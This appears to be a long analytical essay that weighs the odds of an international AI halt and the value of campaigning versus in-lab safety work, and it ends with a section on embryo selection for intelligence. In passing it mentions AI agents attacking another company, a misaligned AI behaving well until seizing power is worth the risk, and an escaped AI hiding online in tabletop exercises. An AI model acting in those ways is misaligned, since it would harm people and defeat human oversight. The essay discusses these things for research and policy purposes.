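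A simple model shows how much difference the first bias can make. Suppose that something badly frightens governments in a fifth of possible futures. Each of the first five conditions has an 80% chance in those futures and a 20% chance in the others. The average chance of each condition is then 32%, and multiplying five of those averages gives 0.3%. But the true chance that all five hold is 6.6%, about twenty times higher, and almost all of it comes from the futures in which governments are frightened. If Washington wants a halt, the chance that governments are frightened rises to 50%, so China's chance of agreeing rises from 32% to 50%. If China agrees too, the chance of getting a text in time is 68%.

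The model also affects what campaigners should work on. Doubling the share of futures in which people are frightened would double the chance of a halt, whereas raising the chance that verification works in those futures from 80% to 90% would increase the chance of a halt by only an eighth.

One halt may also make another more likely. *AI pause the case for ASAP* makes this argument against people who think the world will get only one chance to pause and should save it until AI is more dangerous. They fear that the public will turn against AI safety if an early pause doesn't seem to have averted anything terrible. Both effects are plausible, and there has been no international AI pause to show which is stronger.

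### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity could survive and multiply the chances that each one fails to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau"), or humanity might ban the research (a "cultural plateau"). If extremely powerful AI does arrive, its goals might give it no reason to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried.

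As in Carlsmith's chain, each estimate assumes that the previous ways of surviving have failed. Someone who gives each of the four a 10% chance gets a 66% chance of destruction, and someone who gives each 50% gets about 6%. Raising the chance of a ban by one percentage point helps only if the other three fail, so it adds 0.73 points to the chance of survival for the person who gives everything 10%, but only 0.27 for an imagined optimist who gives alignment 50% and detection 40%.

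Cappelen and colleagues see three obstacles to a ban. First, people disagree about whether AI is an existential threat. Second, governments and companies are tempted by what AI can do, and will find it harder to give up as it becomes part of the economy and private life. Third, even if they all thought AI was too dangerous, each would fear that its rivals would keep developing it, since the developer gets the rewards while everyone shares the risk.

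They also require their ban to protect humanity for thousands of years, so it must be an equilibrium that the parties keep having reason to maintain. Banning only systems above today's level leaves a blurry line to police, while banning all machine learning or computer programming would be clearer but far more drastic. Most alignment pessimists need much less, since a thirty-year halt would be enough if people used it to solve alignment. The failure of bans to last for millennia is therefore only weak evidence against such a halt.

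### The politics in late 2026

The first condition doesn't currently hold. On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the US opposed "anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). SI, short for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general. He said it had some bad elements and needed careful management, but he ruled out the kind of international restriction that a halt requires, and his term runs until January 2029.

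Congress could in principle act without him. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 1 December Democrats had at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the session starting in January. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat voted for a halt, it would also need the votes of 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that a supermajority yet supports rules strong enough to slow the race.

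Many Democrats may not want to go that far either. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on AI superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) writes that companies would need permits from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work on advanced AI, and that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. He thinks it's unclear whether moderate Democrats will support the proposal.

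Chuck Schumer, since re-elected as the Senate Democrats' leader, has promised a different sort of law. His spokeswoman says it would address serious risks "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The Republican Ted Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. Bipartisan safety rules look considerably more likely than a halt.

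China and the US are at least talking. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to China's state news agency, Xi urged joint work to keep AI "under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

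None of these agreements limits how capable an AI system may be. Xi has also offered to help developing countries through open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and a halt would have to restrict such sharing of the most powerful systems. Still, China's present position is weak evidence for or against the 60% in the table, because the current US government rejects a halt and China has had no reason to reveal what it would accept from one that wanted it.

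The dispute over US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips makes the bargaining harder. It was still going on when the two countries' leaders met, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Wiblin thinks tighter export controls would give Washington more leverage if it ever sought a treaty. But they could also convince Beijing that talk of safety is a way of keeping China behind.

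There may be little time to agree on a treaty. Wiblin cites growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027, and that progress would then speed up greatly. Talks that are still about arranging to compare testing methods are a long way from a treaty with limits, inspections and penalties. If 2027 is right, the 50% in the table seems too high unless negotiators have most of a draft ready before their governments want it.

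### Checking compliance and keeping the deal

Verification looks more promising than the politics. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, writing in Mint, describe a "hardwired pause" that they and other researchers proposed in 2026. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models, for example by building one model's structure and learned parameters into the hardware. Governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available, so people could keep using AI while nobody trained a more powerful system.

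The plan relies on a supply chain with very few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Training a model well beyond today's best would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and anyone cheating would have to disguise this as ordinary commercial use. Inspectors might never notice a small model being trained on a single computer, but that wouldn't matter much at first.

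The three professors think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. The AI Futures Project estimated a similar limit for its own deal. As algorithms improve, inspections that work early in a pause may fail a decade later.

The professors argue that the US and China would be deterred from cheating because they would have to keep dealing with each other, so breaking the deal for an immediate gain would risk larger losses later. This argument is strong for arms that are useful only in bulk, but weaker for superintelligence, because a government that expected to win outright might not care about later dealings. Monitoring would therefore have to catch a violation well before the violator gained from it. The professors admit that politicians may lack the necessary patience, and that the pause could fail without a thorough count of existing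 chips.

The hardwired pause also offers one way people might use the time. With enough cooperation, governments could set aside internationally run sites where scientists use the remaining training chips for declared, open research. Alignment researchers could work there on systems that still learn. But a safe place to do research doesn't guarantee a solution, and the 60% for using the time well has the least evidence of any number in the table.

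### Ways around the chain

A disaster or near-disaster could bring about a halt without years of negotiation. Carlsmith thinks sufficiently frightening failures might lead to global bans that would otherwise seem out of the question. Cappelen and colleagues regard accidents as one of three ways to get a ban, along with a considered decision and persuasion by AI systems themselves. An accident might persuade people that the danger is real and give governments something obvious to agree on, such as banning the capability that caused it.

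They expect an accident to lead to a ban only if it is big enough, AI clearly caused it, and nobody can blame an easily fixed fault. Small accidents are likely but unpersuasive. A persuasive one would have to be larger, which makes it less likely, and the largest might leave nobody to agree to a ban. Scale alone isn't enough, since air pollution kills around seven million people a year and cars more than a million, yet governments have banned neither cars nor polluting machinery as a class.

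The events of 2026 fit this account fairly well. Wiblin says that two events did the most to build support in Congress: the Hugging Face hacks, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another AI company, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. AI had clearly carried out the attacks, but the damage was limited and OpenAI could promise better containment. Wiblin guesses that it will take another event at least as shocking to change Trump's mind or produce a majority that could override him. He wants people to draft good laws now, because willingness to act might suddenly grow tenfold or a hundredfold.

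If a ban depends on accidents to prompt it, preventing accidents can make the ban less likely, as Cappelen and colleagues point out. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, no ban follows, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. They conclude that some safety work should aim to make accidents lead to bans. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since prevention avoids real harm and any one accident may barely change the chance of a ban. Pessimists also have reason not to wait for an accident, because the first unmistakable warning could come too late. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system might behave well for a long time after its release, until seizing power was worth the risk of being caught.

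The US could also stop its own companies first, as the Sanders–Casar bill would, and then offer China a mutual halt. This needs the same votes in Congress, but American negotiators could point to the halt as proof that they were serious. If China kept going, though, the US would gradually lose its lead, and a later president or Congress might abandon the halt. Control over chip-making equipment would slow China down, but only if the Netherlands and other allies cooperated.

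States could also stop each other's dangerous AI projects without an agreement, by threatening sabotage, an option MIRI considered and rejected. The chips needed for a large training run would make such a project easier to find, but the hardwired-pause paper acknowledges that a government could disguise the run as ordinary use of the chips. The standoff would also have to last for years without a mistake on either side.

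Suppose, again with invented figures, that the negotiated route has a 5% chance, a disaster leading straight to a halt 4%, a US-first halt 2% and mutual threats 2%, each assuming that the routes before it have failed. The other three routes raise q from 5% to about 12%. The extra halts would probably be worse, made in panic or held together by fear. If humanity survived 40% of those and 60% of the negotiated ones, the chance of surviving through a halt would rise from 3% to about 6%. Adding a point to h would then raise the chance of survival by 0.12 points instead of 0.05. This more than doubles the value of preparing for a halt, but adding a point to n, which helps if there is no halt, would still raise the chance of survival by about 0.88 points.

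### A halt that never ends

Some people worry that a halt would be permanent. Holly Elmore left a job in animal welfare to campaign for a pause, and more than one person told her they feared that artificial general intelligence would "never get built" if she succeeded. She writes in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that this response made no sense to her, especially from people who had recently been preparing to die with dignity.

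There are reasons to fear that a halt on AI would last too long. Carlsmith believes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the US to use less nuclear power, and that this plausibly did more harm than good. Bans on human cloning have also lasted, and they rest mainly on ethical objections that better technology wouldn't remove. A halt on AI would also create its own defenders. The hardwired-pause paper warns that companies with approved models could become privileged monopolists. Those companies would then profit from keeping newer models illegal. Restarting would also be slow once the old training chips were gone.

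Some proposals call for a permanent halt. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts Sanders's permanent prohibition of superintelligence with OpenAI's idea of raising limits on AI as safety techniques improve. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, instead calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety, according to EA Crux Project's *Pause Advocacy*. Such a consensus could take decades, and a cautious minority of scientists might be able to delay it further.

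Under a permanent halt, people would also keep dying of diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that people who fear dying before such cures exist arrange to have their brains preserved, in the hope that later technology can revive them. They think even this offers better odds than a rogue superintelligence. They add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want their families put in such danger. Brain preservation is unproven, so the reply will persuade only people who already think the race to superintelligence is close to hopeless.

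More generally, keeping a halt in place takes continuous effort. Every year, governments would have to maintain inspections, renew agreements and resist the temptation of enormous wealth, and a later legislature could repeal even a ban that was meant to be permanent. Cappelen and colleagues give examples of technologies restrained after accidents, but note that in none of them has the effect on development lasted a thousand years. Someone who is 80% sure that a halt would collapse can consistently give it at most a 20% chance of lasting forever.

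Negotiators could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on what would end the halt, as Plan A does with its rising ceiling and its target of 2040. But a fixed date gives each side a reason to prepare for a race on the day the limits end.

The earlier calculation of what survival through a halt is worth also applies here. If h is 60% and n is 10%, someone who thought a future without superintelligence was worth nothing should still prefer a halt unless they were more than 83% sure that the halt would never end. If n is 1%, that threshold rises to 98%.

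## Published probability estimates and what they imply

Several people have published estimates that can replace the invented values of q, h and n. The fullest set is in a supplement to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, wrote the supplement to compare its plans, and *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his figures. He estimated the chance that humanity would avoid a takeover by misaligned AI, assuming each plan began in early 2029. He gave 72% for Plan A, the verified US–China slowdown; 50% for Plan B, in which the US sabotages Chinese AI projects and uses the extra lead for safety work; 40% for Plan C, in which the leading company uses some of its own lead for safety work; and 25% for Plan D, the race. He gave 45% for "Plan C+", a variant of Plan C in which US regulation slows the companies by at least two months.

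Lifland expects Plan A to allow far more safety work than Plan D, with a million researcher-years compared to 200. He also expects about six years between AI that automates coding and AI that could take over under Plan A, but only about one year under Plan D. He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact estimates, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

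Five of the authors also estimated how likely each plan is to happen. They gave Plan A between 3% and 15%, and all five thought Plan D was the most likely. Thomas Larsen, who led the project, gave Plan D 50%, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean each gave it 30%, Greenblatt gave it 28% and Lifland gave it 25%. 80,000 Hours reports a range of 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it", and the looser description may explain the higher figures. Kokotajlo said on the same podcast that even Plan A would carry roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compared to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

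The table compares these figures with several others, all converted to risks. Greenblatt published an earlier set in October 2025. Scott Alexander gave one set in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, before Plan A came out, and another in a later argument that Zvi reproduces. The two most pessimistic entries come from Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* and from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario.

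| Who | Chance of a halt | Risk with a halt | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, October 2025 | – | 7% | Up to 75%, if almost nobody works on safety |
| *AI 2040* authors as a group | 3–15%, or 5–20% for something like Plan A | 19–30% | – |
| Lifland's comparison | – | 28% | 50% (B), 55% (C+), 60% (C), 75% (D) |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | – | About 15% | About 70% (C), 90% (D) |
| Larsen, 2026 | – | – | About 70% (C) |
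| Dean, 2026 | – | – | About 50% (C) |
| Brendan Halstead, 2026 | – | – | About 33% (C) |
| Greenblatt, 2026 | – | – | About 20% (C), 45% (D) |
| Alexander, before Plan A | 40% | – | Slightly over 20% |
| Alexander, late 2026 | – | – | Under 10% for an excellent Plan C+; 25% across all futures |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | – | – | Close to 100% with existing techniques |
| Commenter, 2026 | – | – | 98% if the companies carry on as they are |

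These estimates cover different events. Most of the *AI 2040* figures are for a takeover by misaligned AI, while Kokotajlo's 15% is for total catastrophe. Alexander's original 20% was the chance that the first AI systems too powerful to stop would want to eliminate humanity. If they didn't, he gave a 30% chance that something else, such as a dictatorship or a nuclear war, would permanently curtail humanity's potential. Together, these give a 44% chance of losing most of what the future could hold. Lifland gives Plan A a 42% chance of leading to what he calls a great future, and Plan D a 10% chance. Someone who cares mainly about reaching a great future should therefore use lower values for both h and n.

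### Why estimates of a halt differ

Alexander helped to write *AI 2040*, but his 40% is at least double any figure his co-authors give, partly because he expects governments to have more time. He gave even odds that AI could do 90% of knowledge work by 2034, and even odds that the point of no return would come within ten years after that. Kokotajlo gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Someone who expects twice as many years of negotiation, elections and frightening incidents should give a treaty a better chance, even if they have the same view of the politicians.

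The estimates were also for different agreements. Alexander estimated the chance that the US and China would agree on a well-designed pause before the point of no return. Plan A is a more specific and demanding deal because it also requires companies to publish nearly all of their AI research.

Alexander gave a much lower chance, 15%, that talks would produce a well-designed pause if the US decided at the time of writing that it wanted one and approached China. China has reason to accept because it is losing the race, but he had heard from China experts in Washington that it hardly ever agrees to anything, and he expected the Trump administration to mishandle the talks. The 40% estimate doesn't assume that Washington wants a pause, but it is higher because it allows time for conditions to change. He gave a 50% chance of a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster as frightening as the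 September 11 attacks or the start of the COVID pandemic. He also thought that almost any Democratic president would be more open to a pause than Trump.

### Alexander's 90% and Habryka's objection

The lowest estimate of risk without a halt comes from Alexander, who estimated that a really good Plan C+ had a better than 90% chance of working. He was replying to Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and had said that a country should be willing to risk war if a foreign company was working towards superintelligence. Alexander argued that willingness to risk war would matter in only a small fraction of futures, those in which the US government was very worried about alignment and China wasn't.

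Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect that one side could solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander then explained how he had reached his figure of "90%+". His overall estimate of doom was 25%, up from the 20% he had published earlier. He guessed that the risk under an excellent Plan C+ would be a little less than half as large, because that world would be much better than the one he expected. That puts the risk at about 12% and the chance of avoiding doom at about 88%, which is trivially different from "90%+".

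The bigger weakness is that this calculation leaves out how long alignment takes, which was the point of Habryka's objection. It halves whatever overall risk a person starts with, so someone who starts at 90% would still put the risk at 45% under even an excellent Plan C+. Alexander had earlier estimated that a very good alignment team would lower the risk by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre one, but he was imagining a team with plenty of computing power and years to work, which is more time than a lead of six to twelve months would give it.

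Alexander's risk estimate of 10% for an excellent Plan C backed by regulation seems roughly consistent with Greenblatt's estimate of about 20% for an ordinary Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk at about 70%. Zvi lists several ways a risk above 90% could be right: the AI companies might carry out a workable strategy badly, the strategy might not be workable, or people might solve alignment and then do something disastrous with the resulting AI.

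Alexander's 90% also applies only to an excellent Plan C+, whereas n is the chance of survival averaged over all futures without a halt. Even an ordinary Plan C, as described in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, assumes that a responsible company is in the lead and that its leaders will accept major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. If an excellent Plan C+ made up a tenth of the futures without a halt, replacing the 90% with 45% would lower n by only 4.5 percentage points. n could easily depend more on how often companies and governments behave that well than on the chance of survival when they do.

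### Yudkowsky's near-certainty

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says he would accept an AI system that performed some decisive feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people, though he is sometimes accused of demanding proof of perfect safety. He thinks humanity isn't on course for even that, because existing techniques can't meet the request "please don't disassemble literally everyone with probability roughly 1". The title of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same claim about n without a number and leaves q open. The closest their institute has come to an estimate of q is Bourgon's remark that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save anyone.

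Yudkowsky also thinks that if researchers could get from near-certain doom to anything noticeably better, they could probably get the risk below 5% with only slightly more work. The first point of n would then take almost all the effort, and the next ninety very little. If he's right, a modest advance in safety at a frontier company would barely raise the chance of survival, and dividing a budget by an average cost per point would be badly misleading. But n could rise very quickly if somebody found the missing idea, which is a reason to keep some people looking for it.

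The commenter who gave 98% has a similar view of n but also doubts h. They think regulating AI research while letting it continue would barely reduce the danger, since someone might publish an algorithm efficient enough to make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Even if only the US and Chinese governments had such an algorithm, the commenter would put the probability of extinction within three years at 95%. They would therefore gain little from campaigning for Plan A and much more from campaigning to ban the research and its publication.

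### Where the preferred route flips

Kokotajlo and Greenblatt helped write the same scenario and recommend the same plan, but disagree greatly about what happens without it. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding takeover and Greenblatt gives 55%. Suppose, for simplicity, that every future without a halt is a race like Plan D. Giving both men the same q (10%) and h (75%), which lie within the authors' ranges, isolates the effect of that disagreement. The gains are in percentage points of survival.

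| | Kokotajlo's n (10%) | Greenblatt's n (55%) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance of survival | 16.5% | 57% |
| Gain from one more point of q (campaigning) | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Gain from one more point of n (inside-lab work) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gain from one more point of h (enhancement) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Campaigning beats inside-lab work if a point of q costs less than this share of a point of n | 72% | 22% |

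If raising q by one percentage point takes half the resources of raising n by one point, campaigning is the better choice when n is below 30%, and work inside the companies is better when n is above 30%. Kokotajlo's estimates favour campaigning, and Greenblatt's favour work inside the companies. Lifland's estimate of 25% for n also favours campaigning, but only narrowly.

The other two probabilities, q and h, matter much less to the disagreement. Moving q across the full range of estimates, from 3% to 15%, shifts the flip point only from about 27% to about 33%, and moving h from 70% to 81% shifts it from 25% to 36%. Neither change would put Kokotajlo and Greenblatt on the same side, but a change in the resources needed to raise q relative to n could. If raising q by a point took a fifth of the resources needed to raise n by a point, both should campaign, and if it took three-quarters, both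 should favour inside-lab work. None of the published estimates covers that ratio, although the choice of route depends on it about as much as on n.

Treating every scenario without a halt as a race also leaves out one of safety staff's main aims, which is to make their employer behave more like Plan C. Greenblatt gives about an 80% chance of avoiding takeover under Plan C, so moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C would raise his overall estimate of survival by 0.25 points. Moving it to Plan A instead would add at most 0.26, since none of the authors puts Plan A above 81%. Using the 7% risk he gave Plan A in October 2025, the gain would be 0.38 points, still only about one and a half times the gain from Plan C. On Kokotajlo's estimates, moving a point from Plan D to Plan C adds 0.20 points, and moving it to Plan A adds at least 0.60.

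By these estimates, Greenblatt should prefer to make a company more cautious unless a treaty is almost as easy to achieve, while Kokotajlo should prefer the treaty even if it is nearly three times as hard to achieve. This fits Greenblatt's earlier conclusion that most effort should go into Plans C and D. The comparison is rough because the Plan C figures come from the scenario's appendix and the others from Lifland's supplement, and the two may not describe quite the same situation. Lifland's risk estimate for Plan C is about 50% in the appendix and 60% in the supplement.

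Enhancement comes last in the table for both men. Its position improves if effort raises each figure by a tenth of its current value instead of by one point. With Kokotajlo's n, that would add 0.90 points of survival through inside-lab work, 0.75 through enhancement and 0.65 through campaigning. If q is 15% instead of 10%, enhancement adds 1.1 points, campaigning 0.98 and inside-lab work 0.85, so inside-lab work drops from first place to last. The authors would barely argue over a change in q of that size, yet it is enough to change the best route. With Greenblatt's n, inside-lab work stays far ahead at either value of q.

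Alexander's older estimates make a halt look less valuable than either man's do. He put the risk without a pause a few points above 20%, and the risk given that a pause might happen a few points below. If "a few" means two, the risk is 22% without a pause and 12% with one, so each point of q adds only 0.10 points of survival. He still supports more campaigning for a pause, "nervously but committedly", provided it isn't done by certain activists he distrusts. He also thinks that for most individuals, small differences in talent matter far more than which route is better on average, so a table like this one isn't a good reason for a gifted researcher to become a mediocre lobbyist.

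He gives two further reasons for not counting a pause as worth more. One is that pauses are more likely in futures that would have gone better anyway, because extra time and warning shots help both treaties and alignment research. Part of h − n then comes from favorable conditions that campaigners didn't create, so it overstates what they would gain by causing a halt. This problem could affect anyone who estimates survival separately for futures with and without a halt.

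Humanity would still face other dangers during a pause. Alexander estimates a 5% chance each that biological weapons, nuclear war or social decline would destroy humanity over thirty years, or about 14% in total. For someone with his view of AI, that is nearly as bad as the danger the pause is meant to avert. He still expects a pause to be worthwhile on balance, and considers one of about five years an easy choice. For Kokotajlo, who gives the AI race a 90% chance of ending in takeover, an extra 14% risk would be worth accepting.

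### How much weight the numbers can bear

Most of these estimates come from a few people who know one another. Six of them wrote *AI 2040* together, and Alexander contributed to it. They have heard one another's arguments and used the same models of AI progress, so their agreement that Plan A is unlikely provides much weaker evidence than agreement among six strangers would. This shared background also makes their disagreement about n more striking, since Kokotajlo and Greenblatt were still 45 points apart after months of joint work.

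Nobody has scored these forecasts, and most of them never will be scored. A prediction about Plan C can be tested only if Plan C happens, and one outcome wouldn't show whether 30% or 80% was the better estimate. Some of the forecasters have done well on questions that have resolved. Zvi notes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in forecasting AI developments in 2025. That is a good reason to listen to him about the pace of AI progress over the next year, but a weaker reason to trust his odds on a treaty or on how a superintelligence would behave. Kokotajlo doubts that anyone can forecast the politics. He told 80,000 Hours that people in Washington know what is feasible now but are poor at predicting what will be feasible after AI has changed things.

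His group has also run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most began a few months before AI research was automated and usually turned into a race. Leaders often reversed course after a frightening incident, but usually too late. About four games ended with an international shutdown in force, prompted by an escaped AI that was still hiding on the internet, while a secret government project kept running on smuggled chips. Four in 100 is close to the bottom of the range given for Plan A, but it isn't independent support for that estimate, since the same group designed the starting situation and the players decided what counted as realistic.

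Estimates for different plans can also look comparable because the plans share a letter. Greenblatt put the risk for Plan A at 7% in 2025, and his 2026 estimate is at least 19% if the published range includes it. He may have grown more pessimistic, but the two plans also differ, and the later figures allow for less careful versions of the plan.

The work people already do may also shape their estimates. Greenblatt, whose organisation studies how companies can safely use AI they don't trust, gives the best odds of surviving a race, while Yudkowsky, whose institute campaigns for a halt, gives the worst. It isn't possible to tell from the figures whether people choose their work because of their estimates or come to believe whatever makes their work seem worthwhile.

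Social pressure also affects the published figures. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he rounds 18% to 20% because people mock figures that look too precise. He concedes that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. He ends the essay by inviting readers to answer the same questions, including the two about a US–China pause. This survey would collect more opinions, but from people who chose to read his blog and had just seen his numbers.

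## How much intelligence enhancement could deliver, and how soon

Enhancement mostly came last in these comparisons because it would help only after a halt. The comparisons also assumed that enough money could produce much smarter people. Biologists can test parts of that assumption, so the evidence on it is better than the evidence on treaties.

Backers of enhancement want very large gains in intelligence. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might be able to solve alignment. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, wants many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15, so that is an IQ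 of 205. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, and only around a hundred billion people have ever lived.

### Choosing the best embryo

Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers find them through genome-wide association studies, in which they look for correlations between variants and a trait, such as test results, across hundreds of thousands of people. They use the results to calculate a polygenic score, which is a count of the relevant variants in one person's genome, weighted by how strongly each is linked to the trait (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*).

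Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often end up with several embryos. A clinic can take a few cells from each, read the DNA, and transfer the embryo with the highest score. Compared with picking one at random, the average gain in IQ is

expected gain = embryo standard deviation × score accuracy × expected maximum of N draws

The embryo standard deviation is about 10.6 IQ points. Siblings share so much DNA that their polygenic scores have only half the variance of strangers' scores. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the population's 15 points are divided by √2. Embryos would differ by this much if genes accounted for all differences in IQ. The accuracy term, which is the correlation between the score and intelligence, reduces this to the differences the score can predict. The last term is how many standard deviations above the mean the best of N random draws from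 a bell curve will be, on average. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

Karavani and colleagues used a score that accounted for 4.3% of the variation in IQ, so its accuracy was the square root of 0.043, or 0.21. With ten embryos, the formula gives 10.6 × 0.21 × 1.54, or about 3.4 points. Their simulation of 500 couples gave about 3 points, and they expected about 2.5 from five embryos, the typical yield of a round of IVF.

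Having more embryos to choose from soon stops helping much. Going from ten to a thousand would roughly double the gain. Karavani and colleagues estimate that it would multiply the gain by only 1.7, but they used a rough approximation for how the gain grows with the number of embryos.

### Why estimates run from 3 points to 12

Five years earlier, *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) had given much higher estimates. Its main result, reproduced in the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), was an average gain of 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. Shulman and Bostrom assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among a couple's embryos and, in effect, a genetic score that predicted these differences perfectly. This corresponds to an accuracy of 0.71 in the formula above, the value for a perfect score if genes account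 for half of the variation in IQ. Even so, they expected selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years.

The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ in their results because one used the best imaginable score and the other the best available. Karavani and colleagues predicted that a score explaining four times as much of the variation would double the gain to about 6 points. Herasight, a company that sells embryo tests, has since reported a score close to that in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*. The new score accounts for 16.4% of the variation in results on a short reasoning test taken by volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large health study.

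That figure comes from comparing strangers, but embryo selection needs a score that predicts differences between siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that early scores partly picked up on genes that were common in well-off families, which can predict a child's results without causing them. Siblings grow up in the same family, so comparing them removes much of this problem. Among 4,642 pairs of siblings, the new score's accuracy fell modestly, from 0.41 to 0.36. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), at King's College London, found a larger drop in different data.

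Herasight's researchers then corrected for noise in the test, which has 13 questions and takes a few minutes. People who retake it often get a different result, which hides part of any genetic effect. With the correction, and with a sample of American children added, the accuracy among siblings is about 0.45. The correction makes sense for this purpose because an embryo's genes affect its later ability but not the random error in a test score.

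It also largely resolves a dispute with sceptics. The genetics newsletter The Infinitesimal argued in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that even an ideal score could explain only 14% of the variation in IQ between siblings, which would limit the gain from ten embryos to about 6 points. Herasight's uncorrected result is just under that limit, and its corrected result is above it. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used studies of unrelated people to calculate a higher limit of about 9 points. The table uses the same formula for all of these, so some entries differ slightly from the published figures.

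| Score | Variation explained | Accuracy | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used by Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 0.21 | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Herasight, among siblings | 12.6% | 0.36 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| The Infinitesimal's limit | 14% | 0.37 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Herasight, corrected for test noise | 20% | 0.45 | 5.5 | 7.3 |
| Branwen's limit | 33% | 0.57 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| Shulman and Bostrom's perfect score | 50% | 0.71 | 8.7 | 11.5 |

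About 5 points from a typical round of IVF is a reasonable estimate on current evidence, with some reservations. Herasight kept the details of how it built the score secret because it sells the product, so outsiders can't reproduce the result. The score also works less well for people of non-European descent. Among American children, its link with test results was about a third weaker in African Americans than in European Americans, and perhaps 40% weaker in East Asian Americans.

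The Infinitesimal discusses a UK Biobank analysis in which variants associated with higher IQ in their carriers tended to be associated with lower IQ in people whose parents carried them but didn't pass them on. Nobody has a good explanation for this. Sibling comparisons should still give roughly the right estimate for the selected child, but the finding suggests that geneticists don't fully understand what these scores measure.

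### What parents actually get

Losses during IVF remove much of the gain. Some eggs never become healthy embryos, and the embryo with the best score may not survive freezing or implant in the womb. Branwen modelled these losses for two groups of real patients, using a 2016 score with an expected gain of about 3 points from ten embryos before losses. The expected gain fell to 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other. If the losses are similar today, the better score would raise this to between 1 and 2 points.

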